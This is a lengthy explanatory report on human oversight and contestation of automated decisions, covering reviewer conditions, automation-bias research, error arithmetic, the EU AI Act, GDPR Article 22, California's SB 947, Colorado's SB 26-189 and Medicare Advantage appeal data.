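A reviewer needs five things before she can use her power:

- She has independent information, such as the lease or a call to the landlord. Someone who sees only the score and the data behind it can repeat the calculation but can't tell whether the data are wrong.
- She is competent to judge the case and knows how the software tends to fail.
- She has enough time. With 200 files in a seven-hour day, she would have about two minutes for each.
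- She has authority, so the claimant gets paid when she says so. If she can only ask a manager to reconsider, the manager holds the veto.
- She pays no penalty for disagreeing, unlike Nevada's benefit referees, who set off an investigation whenever they depart from the program's draft.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues that largely overlap with these. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, the agency to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to reduce harm to the people affected.

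It is hard to guarantee that a reviewer has the right intentions. The EDPS describes field experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system that was not, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first, even when those interests were only implicit. A reviewer with time, authority and good information may therefore still use her veto to favor her employer at the applicant's expense.

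### Assumptions that make oversight look better than it is

Most of the EDPS paper, published in September 2025, is about assumptions the EDPS considers too optimistic. One is that a decision isn't automated as long as a human supervises it. In 2017 the police in Durham, in north-east England, began using a tool called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided who went into custody and who could join a rehabilitation programme, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as automated by default wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The Durham evidence is thin, though, because it comes from observers and doesn't include a count of how often officers disagreed with the tool.

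Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how much danger someone faces from domestic violence. Outside auditors found that officers went along with its recommendations 95% of the time. As with any override rate, this figure doesn't show whether the officers checked the recommendations carefully or hardly at all.

Another assumption is that the people overseeing a system have the authority to change its results. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades according to each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, the regulator demanded non-disclosure agreements. The government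 abandoned the algorithm's grades after public protests, which shows that it had the power to overrule them all along, while the people meant to check them did not.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change a person's category, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny by their superiors.

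The EDPS also rejects the idea that a reviewer can make up for a defective system. Ben Green made the same argument earlier in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require, so the policies legitimize faulty algorithms. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit its case for public approval. Green's evidence predates today's language models, so it is a poor guide to how often people now catch a system's mistakes, but his proposal to put the burden of proof on the agency doesn't depend on the technology.

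### When review reduces error

Huq's case against human review was that reviewers may add more mistakes than they remove. Let *e* be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Review removes *d* × *e* and adds *f* × (1 − *e*), so it lowers the total error only if

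*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

In 1,000 decisions with *e* = 10%, *d* = 30% and *f* = 5%, the software gets 100 wrong, and the reviewer fixes 30 of them. She also overturns 45 of the 900 correct decisions, so the total rises from 100 mistakes to 115. To reduce the total, she would have to overturn fewer than 3.3% of the correct decisions. The table shows results for the same reviewer with different software.

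| Software's error rate | Mistakes in 1,000 decisions | Fixed | Spoiled | Mistakes after review | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 0.3% |

The reviewer improves a bad system but makes a good one several times worse. In a real office, *d* and *f* would probably change too. She might overturn fewer decisions once she saw that the software was nearly always right, but she might also stop looking closely, since vigilance tends to fall when mistakes are rare. The underlying problem, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine.

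This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the reviewer sees only refusals, and the office considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment. The break-even *f* is then four times higher, or 13.3% when a tenth of refusals are wrong and 1.2% when a hundredth are.

An office can also choose which decisions to review. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, and 60 of those mistakes are among the 200 files with scores closest to the threshold. If the same reviewer checks everything, she corrects 30 mistakes and wrongly reverses 495 correct decisions. If she checks only the 200, she corrects 18 and wrongly reverses 7. This works only when the software's mistakes are concentrated near the threshold, and the EDPS warns that many systems are bad at recognising their own limits. Robodebt's averages would not have been flagged as uncertain, because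 simple division gives an exact result even when an average is the wrong figure to use.

As systems improve, average accuracy becomes a weaker reason for a veto, and the case rests more on rare, grave mistakes. Suppose that software makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions, but one of them evicts a family and is as bad as 100 ordinary ones. If the reviewer catches 30% of mistakes of every kind, she prevents harm equal to 32.7 ordinary mistakes on average. If she also overrules 5% of the correct decisions (*f* = 5%), she adds 49.5 ordinary mistakes, so the veto does more harm than good. But if the grave mistake is easy to spot and she would catch it 90% of the time, she prevents harm equal to 92.7 ordinary mistakes, and the veto is clearly worthwhile. The veto's value therefore depends largely on whether the worst mistakes look serious in the file. She would probably notice a refusal that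 would leave a newborn baby homeless, but she probably wouldn't notice a misrecorded date of birth that has the same effect.

The other remaining reason is legitimacy. If Tasioulas is right that a criminal sentence should come from someone who can answer for it as a fellow citizen, then a court needs a human judge even if software would make fewer mistakes. But this argument holds only if the judge works out the reasons for the sentence, so deferring to software undermines legitimacy as well as accuracy.

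### How much people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A benefits reviewer commits the first when she approves a machine's wrongful refusal, and the second when she pays an invalid claim because no warning appeared.

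Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard breast-imaging scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the moderately experienced, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and for the inexperienced from 79.7% to 19.8%.

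These results provide rough values for *d* and *f*. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and departed from 17.7% of the right ones. At those rates, their review would reduce the number of errors only if the system was wrong more than 28% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is 51%. The calculation is harsh because it counts a rating one step away from the right one as an error, even though the difference may matter little to the patient. The results also don't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult mammograms on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment that did include an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below that baseline.

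Other studies find much less deference. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was weak or absent in the studies that gave experts a task from their own work. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. The pathologists seemed more inclined to reject advice that contradicted their own assessment, whether or not the advice was correct.

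Reviewers can trust a system too much or too little, and both cause mistakes. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but they still show that people can have access to a more accurate system and gain almost nothing from it.

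Later trials tested whether training or a different way of working would help. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial with ChatGPT-4o to compare doctors given erroneous advice with doctors given error-free advice. Sánchez reports that the erroneous advice misled the doctors who received it, even though everyone in the trial had training in AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial that compared using AI as the first opinion with using it as the second. Both approaches produced better diagnoses than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

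That last comparison matters for a veto because a reviewer's power to overrule reduces error only if the reviewer makes the AI's decisions more accurate. Most medical trials instead test whether AI helps doctors. In the Swedish MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women, for example, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readings, and had 44% less reading to do. This is strong evidence for using AI in breast screening, but no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed.

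None of these experiments used the most capable systems of late 2026. A better system would make fewer mistakes, so reviewers would have less reason to check. Missed mistakes would also be harder to study, because researchers would have to invent them.

### Making reviewers better at it

A reviewer can record her own verdict before she sees the software's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and the EDPS suggests it for work that isn't urgent. It takes up most of the time the office hoped to save. The pathology results suggest another drawback, since people who have committed to a view may resist good advice, which would raise *f* along with *d*. An office could limit this by sending every disagreement to a second person instead of letting the first verdict stand.

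Planted errors counter the loss of attention that sets in when real mistakes are rare. Airport security software projects fictitious weapons onto X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed them. A benefits office could similarly insert invented files with wrong recommendations, as long as it sent no letters about them. If it also planted files with correct recommendations, it could estimate both *d* and *f*, which hardly any organisation knows. These estimates need a fairly large sample. A reviewer who catches 6 out of 20 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 54%, while catching 60 out of 200 narrows the range to between about 24% and 37%.

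The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is mixed. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among the pathologists, though there may have been too few cases to show a difference. It did seem to make them follow wrong advice more closely. The effort needed to disagree may matter as much as the total time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An office can remove the extra effort by asking reviewers for a short written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

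Explanations of the software's output are a popular remedy, but the EDPS lists faith in them as a false assumption. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch. A reviewer can check "The declared rent is £900 but the lease says £850" by looking at the lease, but "Low score because of household instability" gives them nothing specific to check.

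The EDPS also recommends having two people check important decisions, either one after the other or separately without seeing each other's verdicts. How their verdicts combine makes a large difference. Suppose each has the same *d* of 30% and *f* of 5% as before, and they err independently. In 1,000 decisions with 100 mistakes:

- one reviewer fixes 30 mistakes and spoils 45 correct decisions;
- two reviewers, either of whom can overrule the software, fix 51 and spoil 88;
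- two reviewers who must agree to overrule it fix 9 and spoil 2.

Only the last arrangement reduces the total error, but it leaves 91 people with a wrong decision that nobody corrects. Two colleagues reading the same file are unlikely to err independently, so the real differences would be smaller.

Reviewing a random sample is cheaper than any of these and is a good way to find out how often the software is wrong. But as the EDPS points out, the harm may already have happened by the time anyone looks, and people outside the sample get no protection. Planted errors seem the best choice for an office that can afford only one remedy, because without them it can't tell whether the others are working.

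### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit and access to essential services. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. EU or national law can waive this two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

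The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

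Together the two articles cover competence and authority well. "Support" could include giving reviewers enough time, but neither article specifies this, and neither protects a reviewer from an employer who dislikes being overruled. Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources for oversight. The duty on automation bias is especially weak, because the radiologists in the mammography experiment could have been aware of the bias and still followed the wrong suggestions.

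Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The Polish scheme might have passed a checklist, since its advisers had authority on paper. Planting errors would be a reasonable middle course, since it tests what reviewers do without requiring a full trial.

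None of these duties applies yet, so they don't currently protect a job applicant whom software rejects. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties were postponed because the technical standards, the procedures for assessing compliance and the Commission's guidelines weren't ready. The extra time would be useful if the standards ended up specifying how well a reviewer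 must perform.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's SB 947 covers far fewer decisions but is more specific about what a reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It concerns discipline and dismissal at work and does not require review of hiring decisions.

Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must give the employee written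 notice that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

The rule about output that nobody can corroborate is stronger than anything in Article 14, because the output fails by default unless someone corroborates it. Letting the reviewer rely on the same data weakens the rule considerably. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a woman for long gaps between scans, but her scanner was broken. A reviewer who checks the scan records will find the gaps and corroborate the recommendation. Likewise, an officer who repeated Robodebt's division would have got the same false debt. An early 2026 version of the bill required a natural person to make the final decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). The final law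 requires only corroboration, which encourages the reviewer to look for evidence that the software was right.

The law also doesn't define "primarily". According to one National Law Review article on the Act, the courts will probably have to settle its meaning. An employer that says its managers gave the score some weight, but not the most, avoids the duties to corroborate and give notice. But once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. California's separate privacy regulations, which have their own definition of human involvement, still apply to the businesses they cover.

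Enforcement has drawn the most criticism. Another National Law Review article (2026) criticizes the Act for not letting employees sue for lost wages or emotional distress. They depend mainly on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce it. They can sue on the state's behalf under an older law, but mostly for civil penalties of $500 per violation. If a proper review costs an employer $50 in staff time, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of a penalty is below 10%. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which makes the risk harder to calculate and probably deters large employers more than the penalty does. A bill in Congress would let workers claim up to $20,000 per violation, or twice that for wilful or repeated ones, but it is unlikely to pass.

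The Act is narrower than its supporters first wanted. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, objecting to what he called "unfocused notification requirements". ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the new one dropped advance notice and protections for gig workers. Unions can agree to waive the Act if their contract expressly covers pay and conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management. For everyone else, the notice must name a person who can give more information about the decision, but the Act doesn't require that person to reconsider it.

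## Letting the people affected contest or block automated decisions

The warehouse worker with the broken scanner can ask her employer for the data behind her dismissal, but she can't make anyone look at the decision again. A right of contestation lets the person affected by a decision challenge it, and obliges a human to reconsider it. A reviewer inside the organisation often sees only the file, but the person affected may know that the file is wrong. People with a shared interest, such as a company's staff, can also block a system before anyone uses it on them.

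### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses Maria a €5,000 loan because a credit agency gave her a low score. The agency has confused her with another woman of the same name, who missed three payments. Maria gets her loan only if five things go right:

- The bank tells her that it refused her and that software played a part. If its website simply offers her a smaller loan at a higher rate, she may not realise that there is anything to challenge.
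- She gets reasons she can check. "Insufficient creditworthiness" gives her nothing to dispute, but "three missed payments in 2025" would tell her at once that the record isn't hers.
- She challenges the refusal. That takes time and confidence, and the bank and the agency may each send her to the other. If she needs the money this week, she will probably borrow it somewhere more expensive.
- A human reconsiders the case using her evidence. A clerk who sees only the same score will confirm the refusal.
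- The remedy reaches the source of the mistake. If the bank makes an exception but the agency leaves the missed payments on her record, the next lender will refuse her too.

Each step between a mistaken refusal and a remedy reduces the number of people who get one. Suppose 80% of wrongly refused applicants learn that software was involved, 70% of those get usable reasons, 20% of those challenge the refusal, reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, and 90% of the corrections arrive in time to matter. Only about 6% of wrongly refused applicants would get a remedy. If reviewers caught every mistake, that would rise to about 10%. If instead half of the applicants with usable reasons challenged the refusal, it would rise to about 15%.

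### Article 22 and the word "solely"

In the European Union, Maria's main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other GDPR articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

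The word "solely" lets the bank argue that an employee approved the refusal, and the agency argue that it only supplied a number. But according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, European guidance and some court decisions require meaningful human involvement, and an employee who rubber-stamps the output doesn't provide it. A court may infer rubber-stamping if an employee never departs from the system's recommendation, but Maria can't easily find out what the bank's employees do.

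A loan applicant in Germany asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain a credit score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the weights secret, and said that lenders made the actual decisions. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the score, which it didn't understand. The Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody objects.

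This places the duty to explain on the organisation that is able to explain, at least when the lender refuses nearly everyone below a certain score. If a bank also weighs savings, income and an interview, it may not draw strongly on the score, and then Maria again faces two organisations that can each deny having made an automated decision.

In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled on how much a credit agency must explain. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be. If the agency objects that this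 would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Suppose the agency starts everyone at 700 points and takes off 60 for each missed payment and 40 for a recent change of address, and the bank refuses anyone below 600. Maria moved house recently and has three missed payments on her record, so she scores 480. If the agency tells her that she would have scored 660 without the missed payments, she can find the mistake. If it tells her only that she would have scored 520 without the move, that is true but useless to her, because the bank would still have refused her.

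The Dutch data protection authority is stricter. According to Mondaq's article, its consultation draft of April 2026 suggests that organisations using an opaque large language model may find it practically impossible to automate decisions lawfully. The article argues that the law doesn't demand perfect explanations, and that a company can still describe its data, its policies, the model version and how it tested the model. Maria would learn a good deal about the system from this, but not why she failed. The agency could change one item in her data and rerun the model, but a small change in wording can alter a language model's answer for reasons unrelated to credit. The Dutch position seems harsh but reasonable for decisions as important as a loan.

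### Changes in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, a lender could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to drop the change, which suggests those governments may share the concern.

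Negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI half of the package on 7 May 2026, but the new Article 22, in the other half, was still a proposal in June. By then the two halves had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In Britain, Maria would have much the same right to object afterwards but less protection beforehand, so more would depend on whether she objected.

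Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's Article 22 misses, because it applies even when a human has the final say. People significantly harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of its main elements and of the part a high-risk system played in it, but Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. People also may not be able to rely on it before December 2027, because lawmakers postponed the rules that define a high-risk system in July 2026, though they didn't postpone Article 86 itself.

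### Colorado's law

Colorado's SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, avoids the word "solely" and covers software that materially influences a decision about education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as amended by the Senate on 6 May, counts ranking and scoring as ways to influence a decision, so it can cover a filter that decides which applications a recruiter sees. It excludes some fraud-prevention tools, which could matter to benefit claimants flagged by one.

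After a refusal, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the software played. The person can then ask to see and correct their data and request "meaningful human review". According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider relevant primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the system's output without defaulting to it. The requirement to consider primary evidence is the most valuable of these. Under California's SB 947, a reviewer can corroborate a dismissal from the same data the software used, but in Colorado Maria's reviewer would have to look at payment records.

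The right to correct data doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Maria could have the three missed payments removed, but she would still need someone to recalculate the score and reconsider the refusal.

The organisation owes Maria that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose checking her file costs the bank $80 and the loan would earn it $60. The bank could argue that a review isn't commercially reasonable, even if being refused the loan means she loses the car she drives to work. On that reading, an organisation could consider the cost of a review but ignore the harm a mistake does to the applicant, which would hurt people seeking small loans or low-paid jobs most. The Senate version's definitions don't cover the phrase, so the courts may have to interpret it.

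| Law | Decisions covered | What the affected person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and a right to contest, plus an explanation under other articles |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a right to contest |
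| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems | An explanation, but no reconsideration |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions that software materially influences | Notice, correction of facts, and human review if commercially reasonable |

Maria couldn't sue under the Colorado law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix the problem first, according to National Law Review.

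For now he can't enforce it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state's earlier AI law, which SB 26-189 replaced. The US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the earlier law compelled companies to speak, forced them to take account of race and sex, and was too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. The replacement is narrower but relies more on notices, so the compelled-speech argument may still matter.

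On 27 April a judge approved an agreement between xAI and the attorney general. It bars enforcement of either law for violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the state scheduled a public hearing on those rules for 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have asked the attorney general to revisit his draft, partly because they would have so little time to comply. People in Colorado may therefore have a right at the start of 2027 that nobody can yet enforce for them.

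### Few people appeal

Figures from American health insurance show how often people challenge decisions and how often they succeed. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to the US government's own health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before providing expensive care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

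At these rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 115 appeals and about 93 reversals, while 885 refusals go unchallenged. If each reversal corrects a mistake, and more than about a tenth of the 885 were mistaken, then appeals correct fewer than half of all mistakes. If the 885 were wrong as often as the refusals that people appealed, appeals correct only about one mistake in nine. The true share is probably higher, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some reversals may also have happened because the doctor later supplied missing paperwork.

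The pattern varies with the kind of care. The inspector general of the US health department studied requests for care after a hospital stay, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the results. The last column below is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
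|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Appeals of refused nursing-facility stays almost always succeed, while those for long-term hospital stays usually fail. Yet in all three rows, more than 80% of refusals stand.

Patients have good reasons not to appeal. They are ill, and an initial refusal delays this kind of care by five or six days on average. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* adds that many don't understand insurers' refusal letters. Patients who win may also have to appeal again. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) quotes the head of a nursing-home chain who had helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". As Huq warned, a right that people have to claim favours those able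 to claim it.

Insurers can also profit from wrongful refusals despite losing nearly every appeal. The US government's own Medicare scheme pays about $16,000 for an average nursing-facility stay. If an insurer wrongly refused 100 stays at that price, it would have to pay for 17 after appeals at the rates above. It would avoid about $1.3 million, minus whatever it spent on other care for the remaining 83 patients. Losing an appeal costs it little more than it already owed. The one real penalty comes if an insurer upholds its own refusal, because it must then send the case to an independent reviewer, and losing there damages the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers may reverse so many refusals at the first stage to avoid this.

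KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the latest figures, which show a lower success rate of 67% in 2025. This may not be a real fall, because the figures include only the largest insurers and leave out urgent requests. In the same data, appeals succeeded 47% and 43% of the time in two other kinds of American health plan, which have no automatic independent review. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of an outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look at appeals more carefully.

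### How much of this is automated

It is hard to know how many of these refusals began with software. Federal rules let Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms, but a suitable health professional must review decisions about medical necessity. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes a survey of companies selling individual health insurance, which is a different product from Medicare Advantage. In that survey, 68% of companies used AI to approve requests or were exploring it, but only 12% were using or exploring it to refuse them.

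The best-known dispute concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth group company that handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's sample. It refused 14% of them, while insurers' own staff refused 11%, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). When patients appealed, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, says in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that naviHealth decides by algorithm. naviHealth's parent company denies this, saying that doctors make the decisions and that the tool, nH Predict, only helps to plan a patient's recovery.

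Families of two patients who died sued UnitedHealth in 2023, claiming that the tool overrode doctors and had a 90% error rate. That figure appears to be the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed. Few people appeal, so it doesn't measure the error rate for all decisions. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool and about how the company pays and assesses the staff involved, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from the trade publication Becker's.

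The algorithm can't fully explain the reversals, whatever the documents reveal. If patients appealed naviHealth's refusals about as often as other refusals, insurers must also have reversed roughly 92% of the others that were appealed. Washington state may provide better evidence. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*, insurers there have had to report what share of their refusals involved AI since June 2026.

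To help people who never appeal, an office can review a random sample of unchallenged refusals, and when several appeals expose the same fault, it can recheck every similar case. The inspector general recommended collecting data on each request and fixing problems in the initial reviews. The agency in charge of Medicare did not clearly accept or reject this recommendation.

### Groups that can block a system

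A group can protect people who would never make a complaint. In Germany, the staff of a workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers much ordinary workplace software.

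If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore veto what the employer tries to do alone, but the employer's side and the chair can together outvote it. The council can still gain a lot by negotiating. In the warehouse, it could agree to the use of scan records for tracking stock, but not for dismissals unless a manager has checked the scanner. That would protect every worker with a broken scanner, including those who would have left without objecting.

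German works councils' veto depends on whether a system lets the employer monitor employees, so it covers many systems but not every harm they might cause. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. A bank's works council can bargain over software that records how often loan officers overrule a credit score, but not over whether the score is fair to loan applicants. Fewer than half of German private-sector employees have a works council.

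Unions can also write limits into collective agreements. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won an agreement under which film and television companies couldn't require writers to use AI or treat its output as source material. Writers could still use AI if the company consented. That agreement is about who does the work, but the Teamsters union's contract with the delivery company UPS comes closer to limiting automated decisions. It bars UPS from dismissing a driver solely because of satellite tracking data, except for dishonesty.

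The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, both individually and as a group. EU institutions put their number at more than 28 million, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can get written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change automated monitoring or decision systems, and larger platforms must pay for an expert to advise the representatives. The representatives cannot veto the systems or the changes.

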